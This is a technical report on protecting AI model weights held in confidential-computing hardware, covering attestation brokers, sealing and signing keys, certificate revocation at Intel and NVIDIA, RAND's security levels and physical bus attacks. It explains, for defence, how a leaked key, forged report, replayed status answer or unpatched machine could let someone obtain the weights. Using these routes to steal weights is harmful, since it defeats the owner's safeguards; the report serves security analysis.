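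This protocol helps a genuine CVM defend itself against its host by making it harder for an operator to swap the GPU or change its settings after the check. However, a remote owner learns that the protocol is in use through the CPU's attestation, and an attacker with a leaked CPU key could forge a report claiming that it is, even if there is no CVM, protected link or GPU. The attacker could also forge the measurement of a malicious virtual machine. That machine could complete the whole protocol with a genuine GPU and accept it, and the owner would see nothing wrong.

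These three remedies fail for the same reason. The broker sends the decryption key to the CPU side, which it trusts because of the CPU's report. Identifying the attached GPU more accurately doesn't help if the key goes to an impostor.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, only the GPU can obtain the decryption key, not the CPU. The GPU would generate a key pair inside its protected hardware and include the public key in its signed report. The broker would encrypt the decryption key with that public key, and the CPU would forward the encrypted message but couldn't read it. An attacker could still forge the CPU's report or forward a GPU's report from another building, but only the GPU that signed the report could decrypt the message.

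This would take more than a change to the report. The GPU needs its own identity and a safe place for its keys, which certain GPU designs have lacked, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). The H100 has both, but NVIDIA's current design gives the CVM full privileges to configure the GPU, and a hostile CPU could use them to load a program that copies the weights out. The GPU itself would therefore have to control which programs can access the weights, and include those programs in its measurements.

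Such a design would still depend on the GPU's keys staying secret, since an attacker with a leaked device identity key could forge a GPU report containing their own public key. It also would not protect users' prompts if the CPU handled them in plaintext. But a key stolen from an Intel or AMD processor would no longer be enough to obtain the weights, which would remove the weakness that TEE.fail exploited.

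## Stored weights and the lesson of stolen sealing keys

An attacker with a stolen signing key gains something only if somebody accepts a false report. An attacker with a stolen sealing key can decrypt every file that the enclave sealed with it, including copies made long before the theft. This can be done offline and without anyone else's cooperation.

Suppose the operator in the running example copies a sealed file in January and extracts the sealing key in June. Even if Intel fixes the processor flaw in July, that key still opens the January copy. If the file contains the key to the weights, the operator can read the weights.

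A stolen PCK exposes old copies of the encrypted weights for as long as the broker keeps releasing the key that decrypts them. The operator can use the PCK to forge a new report, request that key, and decrypt every copy they have kept. The PCK can't decrypt broker replies that the operator recorded earlier, because it is only a signing key and the broker encrypts each reply with a public key that the CVM generated for that request.

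### The keys that protect the weights from disk to GPU

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the broker can use envelope encryption. The company encrypts the weights with a weight key and encrypts that key with a wrapping key. The wrapped weight key can be stored on the server's disk beside the weights, because only the broker has the wrapping key. At startup, the CVM sends the broker the wrapped weight key and its attestation report. The broker unwraps the key and sends it back, encrypted for that CVM.

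| Where the weights are | What protects them | Who holds the key | How long the key lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted on the server's disk | The weight key | The broker can unwrap it; the CVM receives it at startup | As long as the company uses that encrypted copy, possibly years |
| In the CVM's memory, readable by the CVM | The CVM's memory encryption key | The CPU's memory controller | Until the CVM stops |
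| In a shared buffer and on the PCIe bus | A session key for the GPU's copy engine | NVIDIA's driver in the CVM, and the GPU | Until the session ends or the GPU resets |
| In the H100's memory, in plaintext | The GPU's firewall and packaging, with no encryption | Nobody | Not applicable |

The shared buffer is necessary because the GPU can't read the CVM's private memory. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver encrypts data with a session key and places it in ordinary memory, which the host can see. The GPU's copy engine then fetches the data and decrypts it into the protected region of GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode also keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, but they did not test this. Gu and colleagues say the GPU needs plaintext there to compute.

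The weights are on the bus only briefly. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second of encrypted traffic to one Blackwell GPU. At that rate, a terabyte of weights takes about 100 seconds to load through one GPU, or 12.5 seconds if eight GPUs each load an eighth of it and the disk can keep up. The encrypted copy on the disk and any backups of it may last for years.

### Why the GPU has little to seal

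The published descriptions of the H100 mention no sealing key for customers' data. The GPU doesn't need one, because it doesn't keep the weights when it restarts. Gu and colleagues report that its security processor can trigger a reset that deletes all session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it again. The driver then negotiates a new secret with the GPU, and the CVM sends the weights again.

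An operator could record the encrypted traffic on the bus and try to get a key to decrypt it later. A leaked session key would decrypt that session's traffic, but a stolen device identity key (DIK) probably wouldn't decrypt any. The driver and the GPU negotiate their shared secret using a standard protocol called SPDM, in which each side normally contributes a fresh random value and the long-term key only signs the exchange. Someone who stole the DIK afterwards could impersonate the GPU but would still lack the random values needed to decrypt the recorded traffic.

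This would change if designers let the broker send the weight key directly to the GPU, since the GPU would then need a private key for decryption. If the GPU generated a new key pair at every startup, a stolen private key would open only the replies sent since that startup. If it used one permanent pair, or derived the same pair from its fuses each time, a thief could open every reply ever recorded. SGX's sealing keys have this weakness, and the current GPU design avoids it.

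For now, then, the long-lived secrets are on the CPU side and at the broker.

### Three ways to keep the weight key across restarts

When a CVM stops, it loses its memory encryption key, and with it everything in its memory. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, by Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential AI, gives this as the reason for managing a long-lived secret outside the machine. Machines in a large service start and stop all the time, and each one needs the weight key every time it starts.

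The first option is to seal the weight key to the chip, so that the CVM can recover it after a restart without contacting anyone. SGX lets enclaves do this. AMD's security processor can derive a comparable sealing key for a CVM, and can derive it from the same secret as the signing key. Someone who extracted that secret, as researchers have done on Zen 3 processors, could probably derive both keys.

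A virtual TPM is more flexible. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that records hashes of the software a machine starts, and it can refuse to release a stored key if the hashes don't match the expected values. A virtual TPM does the same job in software for a virtual machine, and can move with it to another server. But its contents also have to survive a restart. If the host runs the virtual TPM, the operator can read its contents. If it runs in the CVM's protected memory, it has to encrypt them with another key before saving them to disk, and that key must come from the chip or from a broker. A virtual TPM therefore makes keys easier to manage, but it still depends on a long-lived key kept somewhere else.

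The company can also have the CVM attest and fetch the weight key from the broker at every start. The server then stores nothing that its own hardware can decrypt.

| | Sealed to one chip | Virtual TPM | Fetched from a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays on the server | The weight key, encrypted with the chip's sealing key | The weight key, inside the TPM's encrypted contents | The weight key, encrypted with the broker's wrapping key |
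| What a thief would need | The sealing key | The key to the TPM's contents | The wrapping key, or a signing key that the broker trusts |
| What the theft exposes | Every sealed copy from that chip and program, old or new | Every saved copy or snapshot, with all the other secrets in it | With the wrapping key, every weight key it protects; with a signing key, whatever the broker still releases |
| Can the owner refuse the thief? | No | Only if the TPM's key comes from a broker | With a signing key, yes; with the wrapping key, no |
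| Can the server restart if the broker is down? | Yes | Depends on where the TPM's key comes from | No |

The broker is the best choice against a thief who has a signing key, because every theft requires a request that the company can log and refuse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which someone runs an old, flawed program that still has permission to get the key. The company can withdraw that permission by removing the program from the broker's list. If the key were in a sealed file instead, the operator could start the old program on the same chip and let it unseal the key without sending the company a request.

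### What the broker has to recognise, and where it should run

A broker may release a key to a machine without identifying which program on that machine will use it. Confidential AI had this problem with Kubernetes, a system for running applications in packages called containers. The attestation report covers the software the machine loads at launch, but Kubernetes starts the containers afterwards. Two containers on one machine would have the same report, so either could fetch the other's secrets.

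The company says its product solves this by giving each application its own identity and tying that identity to the report, which has a free field for data supplied at runtime. A container running a different program, or the same program with different start-up options, would be able to read the encrypted files but wouldn't receive the key. The options matter because a harmless program might have a setting that makes it write the weights to a log.

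Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the broker:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, and may already know how to check attestation reports. But anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the access policy, grant themselves permission and decrypt the weights. The provider has access to the service too.
- On a machine of its own, the owner avoids that risk. The owner then has to build a secure key service, check reports correctly and protect a connection over the internet.
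- Inside the TEE, the broker can generate the key and never let it leave. But some confidential virtual machines have no persistent storage that the operator can't read, so the broker may have to stay running and keep the key in encrypted memory.

Under the first of these, the company in the running example would have to trust the operator with the key if the operator also ran the key service. The third is less safe than it looks because it places the most valuable key on hardware that the operator can touch. An operator with an interposer might extract it, much as Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from the Secret network's enclave. Confidential AI also runs its broker in a CVM, so the broker's safety depends on who has physical access to the server. Until server TEEs resist physical attack, the company is probably better off with a broker in a building it controls.

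### What limits the damage from a leaked key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. If 50 servers share a weight key, a thief who gets it from any of them can decrypt the files of all 50, as well as the backups. If each server has its own key, the thief needs both a key and the copy it decrypts. Separate keys help against an outsider who steals a key in one place and files in another, but not against the operator of a single server, who already has a key and a matching copy of the whole model.

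Separate keys also keep the company within the limits of its encryption method. AES-GCM, a common method, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in a single message, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 15 messages. Each message under the same key needs a unique number, and the company uses more of these numbers every time it encrypts the weights again.

**Short-lived grants.** The company could make each permission to fetch the key expire after a few minutes. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the broker offline, or "cold", except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. If a server restarts once a month and the broker is online for ten minutes each time, a forged request can succeed only during those 120 minutes a year, or 0.02 percent of the time.

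An outsider would struggle to act within that window, but the operator can restart the server, wait for the broker to connect and send a forged report in place of the genuine one. Also, only the permission expires, so the key still opens the same files afterward.

**Splitting the key.** The company could create two random-looking shares and give them to brokers run by different organisations:

weight key = share A XOR share B

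XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If share A is 1011 and share B is 0110, the key is 1101. Someone who has only share A learns nothing about the key, because each possible share B would give a different key.

Splitting the key between two brokers protects against a thief or a dishonest employee at one of them. Employees are a concern because even well-defended organisations may give certain staff "break glass" access to all the encryption keys for emergencies or legal compliance, according to experts cited in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). But if both brokers check the same attestation report, an attacker can get both shares with one forgery. The second broker adds protection against a stolen PCK only if it requires something else, such as confirmation from a person that the company expected the restart.

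**Re-encryption.** After a compromise, the company can choose a new weight key, encrypt the weights again and replace the files on its servers. Changing only the wrapping key is much quicker, because the broker re-encrypts only the small weight key instead of a terabyte of weights. This quicker change isn't enough if the weight key has leaked, or if the thief has the old wrapping key and an old copy of the wrapped weight key.

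Even full re-encryption doesn't protect files that someone has already copied. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use "harvest now, decrypt later" for the general problem of a thief storing encrypted weights until a key leaks or the encryption becomes breakable. If the thief has the old files and the old key, they can decrypt the weights even after the company re-encrypts the same model. If they have only the files, the company can still protect the weights by destroying every copy of the old key. It can do this when only its broker could unwrap the key. If servers also kept sealed copies, the operator may have backups of those, and the company can't make the operator delete them.

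These measures therefore work best before anyone has both the files and the key. Once someone has the plaintext weights, the owner can't recall them, and changing the encryption key doesn't affect the copy. To run the model, that person needs only its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

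### What published designs ask for

RAND based its recommendations on interviews with more than 30 experts and set out five security levels. SL4 is for defence against state-backed groups, and SL5 is for defence against top-priority operations by the most capable states. At SL4, RAND asks for confidential computing "when available", on three conditions. The TEE must include protection against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated in the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must run only audited, signed code, and that code may output only the model's responses.

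RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs did not meet the first condition. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model covers an operator who tampers with traffic between the CPU and GPU or removes a GPU from the server, but it excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe its memory. The second condition depends on the first, because a key that never leaves the TEE is safe only if people near the machine can't extract it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the second condition as effectively requiring a broker inside the TEE, so an owner who follows it on today's hardware has to rely on guards to prevent the physical attacks that the hardware doesn't resist.

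RAND asks for those guards as well. At SL4, no one or two people should be able to reach the machines without further approval, and staff may not bring laptops, phones or storage devices near the machines. RAND also asks for four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, so attestation could be at most one of them.

RAND proposes using hardware to limit how much data can leave the building, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. This limit would still work if an attacker had forged a report and obtained the weights inside. For a terabyte of weights, it would allow 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second, so a full copy would take 20 years. A thief may not need a full copy, since models can work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight. RAND suggests assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller,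 in its advice on a similar limit at a lower level. That assumption would cut the 20 years to two or less.

SL5 adds an "irrecoverable key policy", which bans any alternative way to retrieve a key. This removes the emergency access that worried RAND's experts, but an owner who loses the key also loses the copy of the weights it encrypts.

In 2024, RAND said no one could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of around 40 people that aimed to make SL5 an option for American AI companies within three years. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND argues that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 facility for running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping, so its claim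 is about available technology, not a tested facility. It also accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most uses.

Both RAND designs assume that whoever protects the weights can also set the rules for the building. The company in the running example rents its server, so it can't install the data diodes or choose the guards. It would have to rely on the operator for both, or find independent evidence of who controls the machine.

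## Revoking keys across a fleet

When a signing key leaks, every broker that trusts the key must refuse reports signed with it. The device maker can revoke one device's certificate, reject an outdated firmware version on all devices, or replace the key of an authority that certifies devices.

If one device's key leaks, the maker can revoke that device's certificate. Brokers that check for revocation then refuse the stolen key wherever the thief uses it, and other devices keep working. But the maker has to know which device's key leaked. If a design flaw could have exposed the key of any H100, NVIDIA would have to guess which certificates to revoke, or revoke them all.

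Brokers can reject a firmware version without knowing which keys were stolen. If a flaw in the old version exposed attestation keys, every device that installs the fix gets a new key, and brokers refuse all reports from the old version. This doesn't help if a GPU's device identity key (DIK) was stolen, because the DIK is permanent. Intel's PCK, by contrast, changes with the processor's security version.

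If a thief has an authority's key, revoking devices one at a time doesn't help because the thief can always invent more. The maker has to revoke the authority, which also invalidates the certificate of every genuine device under it. Those devices' own keys are still secret, so the maker could certify them again under a new authority. NVIDIA keeps the public key of every GPU and could in principle do this. But verifiers get the device identity certificate from the GPU itself, so NVIDIA would have to put a new certificate on every card or have verifiers fetch it from somewhere else.

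| Response | Leak it repairs | Leak it can't repair | What honest operators have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one device's certificate | One known device's key | Keys stolen from devices nobody has identified | Replace that device, if its key is permanent |
| Reject a firmware version | Attestation keys exposed by a flaw in that version | A GPU's DIK, or any key exposed by a flaw that no update can fix | Update every device that runs it |
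| Replace an authority's key | A stolen provisioner or intermediate key | Keys already stolen from genuine devices | Get a new certificate for every device under that authority |

A stolen root key is even harder to deal with, because each verifier has its own copy of the root certificate. In NVIDIA's Python tools, this copy is a file called verifier_device_root.pem, and someone would have to replace it in every installation.

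### How Intel restores trust after a flaw

Intel has used the firmware response many times, under the name TCB recovery. The most detailed record comes from van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2022 survey better known as SGX.Fail, whose first author also led the work on SGAxe. At that time, TCB recovery went as follows:

1. Intel writes a microcode update that closes the leak. The processor doesn't store microcode permanently, so the machine has to load it again at every start.
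2. SGX treats the operating system as hostile, so Intel can't rely on it to load the update. Intel gives the update to motherboard makers, who build it into a new version of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine.
3. The operator installs the new BIOS and restarts the machine.
4. Intel changes the status that its attestation service returns for machines without the update, from TRUSTED to GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE.
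5. Relying parties refuse machines with the worse status, if they choose to.

Until step 4, a remote broker that goes by Intel's status can't tell a vulnerable machine from a repaired one.

To find out how long step 2 takes, van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers. They extracted about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first on a particular device to fix one of six flaws that break attestation. For the median manufacturer, half of the products had a fix within 52 days of the flaw becoming public. HP took 25 days and Lenovo took 125. These figures understate the delay, because the researchers could not count the products that never got a fix. For comparison, they cite a study of ordinary software in which 78.8 percent of vulnerabilities had a fix by the day of disclosure.

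Operators add their own delay. They usually have to install a BIOS update by hand, and a faulty one can damage the motherboard, so the common advice is to update only when necessary. Van Schaik and colleagues couldn't measure how many people installed the updates, but they suspect that many machines stayed vulnerable.

Intel also waited before changing the status. On 9 August 2022, it disclosed a group of flaws, some of which let an attacker read enclave data. Two months later, the affected machines were still TRUSTED, and Intel planned to change their status by 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. After the researchers told Intel about their results, it moved the date for some machines to 29 November. For some popular servers and desktops, the change came only in January. A relying party that followed Intel's status would have trusted machines with a publicly known leak for at least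 16 weeks.

If Intel had changed the status in August, honest customers would have failed attestation before their manufacturer had released a fix. But the delay also gave attackers more time to use the flaw.

### Services that went on trusting vulnerable machines

Van Schaik and colleagues used the 2022 delay to attack the Secret network, the same blockchain that WireTap and TEE.fail later attacked with interposers. They bought an HPE server that had one of the newly disclosed flaws and registered it as a node. Registration required only a passing attestation, and Intel still rated the server as trusted. The network then sent the server's enclave its consensus seed, the master secret from which it derives the keys to all contract data. The researchers used the flaw to extract the seed. Because the network had never changed it, the seed decrypted old transactions as well as new ones.

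The network responded by revoking its own developer keys, which stopped new nodes from producing attestation reports. It then worked with Intel to block vulnerable machines by their group ID, a number in each report that identifies the processor type and microcode version. This excluded machines with the flaw the researchers had used, although Intel still rated those machines as trusted. But the network kept accepting machines with some of the related flaws, and it couldn't easily replace the seed.

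An owner of model weights could also set a stricter policy than the chipmaker's. Van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to stop serving affected machines as soon as a flaw becomes public, and to plan how to invalidate secrets those machines already have. In the running example, this means the company's broker should have its own list of acceptable versions and a way to change it within hours.

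PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, did the opposite and accepted machines with the GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE status, presumably because its users couldn't be expected to update their BIOS to watch a film. The researchers used Foreshadow, which had been public for four years, to take an attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. With that key, they ran PowerDVD's key-downloading enclave outside SGX, and the company's server sent it the disc-decryption keys. They then played a disc on a Linux machine with no SGX support.

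The company in the running example rents a known number of servers and can write update deadlines into its contract, so it has more control than PowerDVD's maker. It would still face the same pressure, because if the operator is slow to install a fix, a strict broker stops the company's own service at the next restart.

### What has changed since SGX.Fail

In 2022, SGX still relied on EPID, a group-signature scheme that hid which machine had signed a report. This anonymity made revocation slow, because each attestation took more work as more machines in the group were revoked. Van Schaik and colleagues estimated that an attacker could spend $36 million, or $50 per machine, to extract and publish the keys of about 720,000 machines in one group. Once Intel revoked those keys, each attestation by the remaining machines would take about an hour, or 5 milliseconds for each revoked key.

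Under Intel's current scheme, each PCK has an ordinary certificate, and Intel publishes signed lists of revoked certificates. A verifier looks up the certificate's serial number, which takes almost no time even if the list is long. The verifier can also keep a copy of the list for offline use, though the copy goes out of date. Revoking a PCK doesn't necessarily exclude the machine permanently, because on some servers an operator can reset the platform identifier and register again.

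SGX has also disappeared from new personal computers, so the people responsible for BIOS updates are now mostly professionals who run servers. But fixes still arrive in stages. AMD plans to release part of its fix for the Mior attack in December 2026, several months after the first part. Intel has no version that fixes the memory bus attacks, so a broker cannot require one.

### How NVIDIA's status service answers

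NVIDIA opened its certificate status service in July 2023 for the H100 and its manifests, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. In August 2024 it added the switches that connect GPUs. A verifier queries the service about one certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) and gets a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

NVIDIA's remote attestation service uses these answers when it checks a GPU. It has separate error codes for a revoked certificate, an unknown one, and a failure to contact the status service. According to NVIDIA, it returns an empty result in all three cases, so an outage blocks the release of weights instead of letting a revoked GPU through.

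The verifier can put a nonce in its request for a certificate's status, and NVIDIA includes that nonce in the signed answer to prove that the answer is new. This nonce is separate from the one in the GPU's attestation report. In the current version of its results, NVIDIA reports whether the nonce in the answer matched, whether the answer's signature was valid, and, if it revoked the certificate, why.

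NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* lists an option that lets users switch off the status nonce in its tool for checking GPUs and switches together. Without the nonce, someone who can intercept the verifier's traffic could save a "good" answer and replay it until it expires, even if NVIDIA has since revoked the certificate.

NVIDIA's documentation gives a sample command that omits the nonce and does not verify the response's signature. This is harmless for someone who wants to see what a response looks like, but a broker built around the same command could accept a forged one.

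The sample answer is valid for exactly 24 hours. It covers a manifest certificate, so answers about GPUs could be valid for a longer or shorter time. For public websites, the industry's rules in *On-line revocation/status checking availability* allow between eight hours and ten days, so 24 hours is comparatively short.

A thief would also want the key that signs these answers. In NVIDIA's sample, its certificate is valid for three years, until 31 October 2026, and has a standard marker that exempts it from revocation checks. The marker prevents an endless series of checks, each on the key that signed the previous answer. But a thief with that key could keep reporting revoked manifests as "good" until the certificate expired, unless NVIDIA revoked the certificate authority above it.

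NVIDIA's documentation for the service gives no count of revoked GPU certificates. Outsiders can't easily work one out, because the service checks one certificate at a time and they would need the serial number of every GPU. An owner who wants to know how often NVIDIA has revoked a GPU would therefore need to ask NVIDIA. Intel's revocations are easier to count, because anyone can download its lists.

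### Certificates on hold

NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which is a revocation that it can later undo. The status service answers "revoked" for temporary holds as well as permanent revocations, as Nexus, which sells certificate software, explains in its documentation.

NVIDIA uses holds for the manifests of particular driver and firmware versions, and its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the hold as a possible status. With a hold, NVIDIA could suspend a version while it investigates a suspected flaw and restore it if the suspicion proves wrong. If NVIDIA revokes a manifest's certificate, customers have to switch to another version, because verifiers will reject the old one on every GPU. Revoking a manifest's certificate is NVIDIA's closest equivalent to TCB recovery.

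A hold would stop every GPU with that version from passing its next check, so NVIDIA gives customers an option in the verifier to accept manifests whose certificates are on hold. NVIDIA says the option applies to the certificates in the manifests, not to the GPU's own. It is off by default, according to a copy of NVIDIA's instructions on the software-security site Socket.

This option is dangerous for the owner of valuable weights because a hold could be the first public sign of a serious flaw. NVIDIA adds a warning to its results when it finds a certificate on hold, but a broker that reads only the overall true-or-false result would miss the warning.

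The option to accept held manifests can be set through an environment variable, a value that the verifier reads from its system when it starts. The address of the status service can be set this way too, according to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*. If the verifier ran in the CVM and the operator could set these variables, the operator could accept held manifests or direct the verifier to a server that replays old answers. To prevent this, the CVM's measurements would have to include the settings. In the running example, the broker runs the verifier on a machine that the operator can't configure.

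Rejecting a firmware version works best if GPUs can't return to it. NVIDIA does not support rolling back servers from version 1.8.0 or later of its Hopper firmware package to 1.7.1 or earlier. This may stop an operator from using an old flaw to steal a new key, but it doesn't stop a thief who already has an old attestation key from using it without a GPU.

### Why a revoked GPU can't get a new key

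If a certificate in a GPU's chain is revoked, NVIDIA recommends that the customer stop using the device or software and replace it. A leaked DIK leaves no alternative, because nobody can change the key, and a new certificate for it would also validate the thief's copy. The GPU could still run ordinary work, but owners should no longer send it weights whose protection depends on attestation.

A customer would see the same error and the same advice if NVIDIA revoked a certificate authority above the GPU. The GPU's own key might still be secret in that case, and a customer who followed the advice would discard good hardware.

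Intel can recover more easily than NVIDIA from a flaw that an update can fix, because an updated processor can get a new PCK. If a flaw exposed the DIKs of a whole GPU generation, NVIDIA could either revoke every certificate and leave its customers with GPUs that can't pass attestation, or leave the certificates valid and accept that a report from that generation proves little. NVIDIA would have much more reason to hesitate than Intel, which hesitated for months over a status change that customers could reverse with a free update.

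The Open Compute Project's draft includes a second identity key that depends on a random value from the buyer. If a thief had copied only that key, the buyer could give the GPU a new identity by setting a new value in spare fuses. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA's GPUs can do this.

### Repaired memory that looks like tampering

A strict policy also rejects uncompromised machines. One cause is the H100 memory repair described earlier, which changes the GPU's measurements. The repair happens during pre-return diagnostics, so that customers don't send back repairable GPUs. NVIDIA lists five driver versions with which a repaired GPU may fail attestation, and tells customers to upgrade. It says these failures are not a security vulnerability and suggests that customers show the advisory to their security teams.

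The failure appears as a measurement mismatch, as altered firmware would. In its troubleshooting guide, NVIDIA tells customers to stop using the system and find one that passes if a mismatch persists in production mode with supported versions. A customer who had read only the guide might therefore discard a repaired GPU, and one who had read only the advisory might excuse a compromised one. The driver upgrade is a useful test because a repaired GPU should pass afterwards, so the repair doesn't explain a mismatch that remains.

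False alarms become more common on servers with several GPUs, because one failure can stop the whole server. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5 percent of GPUs fail for innocent reasons and that the failures are independent. The chance that a server with eight GPUs has at least one failure is:

1 − 0.995⁸ = 3.9 percent

In a cluster of 1,000 such servers, about 39 would fail to start even though their security was intact. The operator would ask the company for exceptions, and staff who have approved 39 harmless ones are likely to approve the next, which an attacker could exploit. The company would do better to require an explanation it can test, as with the driver upgrade, than to let someone override the broker.

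### Clusters that can't reach the status service

Some operators keep their most sensitive machines off the internet, but "local" verification doesn't by itself remove the need for a connection. In the set-up described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the customer's machine compares the measurements but still gets the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA's services. Intel's local option for checking GPUs has the same dependency. NVIDIA also announced that these services would require an API key, a password for software, from 15 August 2025, so a broker with an expired API key could fail to get an answer even with a working connection.

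For isolated sites, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores manifests and certificate statuses on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. NVIDIA signs the statuses, so an operator can carry them into the building but cannot alter them. They could also pass through a data diode that lets data travel only inward. The operator can still withhold newer statuses and leave the old ones in place.

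If answers expire after 24 hours, a site that receives new ones once a week has valid answers on only one day in seven. On the other six days, it must either refuse to start servers or accept expired answers. If it accepts week-old answers, a revoked key can keep working there for a week.

A stored answer also can't contain a nonce that the verifier chose later, so an isolated site can't use one. The verifier then depends on the answer's expiry time and on a clock that the operator can't turn back.

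Even connected clusters cache certificate status responses to reduce the load on the status service. IETF's *Lightweight OCSP Profile* (2026) describes this load as a concern in systems with hundreds of millions of certificates. If 10,000 servers with eight GPUs each restart after a power cut, their verifiers need the status of 80,000 device certificates. NVIDIA's software can cache a response until it expires or reaches a time limit set by the user, whichever comes first.

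Storing answers helps most with certificates that many GPUs share, such as those of authorities and manifests. Each device certificate belongs to one GPU, which usually attests only at startup, so a stored answer about it is rarely reused within a day. A broker could therefore store answers about shared certificates and request a new answer about each GPU's own certificate before every release. This would close most of the gap for stolen device keys and add few requests.

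### How long a leaked key stays useful

The time during which a stolen key keeps working has three parts:

exposure window = detection time + revocation time + cache lifetime

Detection time runs from the theft until someone who can act learns of it. Revocation time is how long the maker then takes to change the certificate's status. Cache lifetime is the longest a verifier may keep using a "good" answer from before the change, though some verifiers will have older answers that expire sooner.

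A 24-hour cache lasts long enough for a thief to copy a one-terabyte model 108 times over a 10 Gbit/s link. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so each copy takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If the company relied only on the cache's lifetime to prevent the theft of a full copy, it would have to shorten that lifetime to under 13 minutes.

Even that wouldn't stop the operator in the running example, who already has the encrypted weights and needs only the weight key. The key is a few dozen bytes long, so it can be sent over any network almost instantly. A shorter window limits how many other models or owners the thief can reach, but one successful request is enough to lose this model.

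The table shows four cases. The times in the first two rows are invented, and those in the third are based on Intel's dates from 2022, counted from public disclosure.

| Case | Detection | Revocation | Cache | Exposure window | Complete 1 TB transfers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief publishes the key | 1 hour | 4 hours | 24 hours | 29 hours | 130 |
| The same, but the broker asks for a new status each time | 1 hour | 4 hours | None | 5 hours | 22 |
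| SGX flaws disclosed in August 2022, earliest status change | None, already public | 112 days | Not counted | 112 days | 12,096 |
| The thief keeps the key secret | Unlimited | Never begins | Irrelevant | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Removing the cache helps a lot if the other two delays are short, but hardly at all if NVIDIA takes months. The company can avoid both NVIDIA's delay and the cache by removing a rented GPU from its broker's list as soon as it learns that the GPU has leaked a key.

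The calculation also assumes that verifiers enforce the rules. In 2022, thieves leaked two NVIDIA code-signing certificates, which had expired in 2014 and 2018. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, the security specialist Bill Demirkapi pointed out that Windows still accepted both for signing drivers, even though they had expired. Within hours, another researcher was posting links to virus-scan records of malware signed with them.

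### Thefts that nobody reports

The fourth row of the table is probably the most realistic case for stolen weights. The SGX key extractions described in this report are public because researchers wanted to publish them. A thief who wants a model would rather keep the method secret, since publishing it would start the process of revoking the key.

The theft may leave no trace. Copying a key doesn't change the original, so the GPU keeps passing its checks. The thief's reports also pass, and the broker records an ordinary release. If the operator extracted the key, only the people who benefit from the theft know about it.

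An honest operator also has a reason to keep quiet. Reporting that an intruder may have copied a GPU's key would probably mean replacing the GPU, and might mean telling customers why. The operator can foresee these consequences, while the harm from silence falls mainly on the owners of the weights. A contract could change this by requiring prompt reports and having the owner of the weights pay for the replacement.

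The company might instead detect a theft from the stolen weights themselves. Van Schaik and colleagues recommended that PowerDVD divide its users into small groups with different disc keys, so that a pirated film would show which group's key had leaked. The company could similarly make small, harmless changes to the weights, different for each server. If a copy appeared online, the changes would identify the server it came from. This wouldn't work if the thief only ran the model in private, because the company would never see the copy.

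The company needs limits that work even if nobody notices a theft. It can set each GPU's entry on the accepted list to expire when the rental ends, so that the company's broker will then reject a key stolen during the rental. The company would have to set the date in advance, and a thief could still use the key to obtain the weights until then.

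## Proving where the hardware is and who controls it

The chipmakers rely on a server's operator to keep anyone with a probe away from the server's memory. But in the running example, the company doesn't want to trust the operator, and the attestation report doesn't show who controls the machine.

### What the chipmakers exclude and what services promise

In its notice about TEE.fail, AMD excluded physical attacks in general. Goodin, in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, quotes a narrower statement that AMD sent later. In it, AMD says SEV-SNP can help against offline attacks, such as reading memory modules after cutting the power, but doesn't cover a probe on the bus while a virtual machine is running.

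An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully protecting memory against physical attacks would make servers significantly more expensive to own, and that Intel is still looking for a better balance. NVIDIA replied that physical controls, together with safeguards such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. But the attackers had forged TDX reports, so the protection NVIDIA describes depends mainly on the physical controls.

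Many services describe TEEs as if physical attacks weren't excluded from the threat model. Goodin found NVIDIA itself claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Signal told its users that server owners couldn't reach the keys inside SGX, and Anthropic wrote that the enclave in a proposed design for private chats included protections against physical attacks. Goodin counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave confusing or false assurances, although some companies describe the limits accurately elsewhere. Meta said that WhatsApp has extra protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but didn't dispute that the attacker could take secrets out of the AMD TEE.

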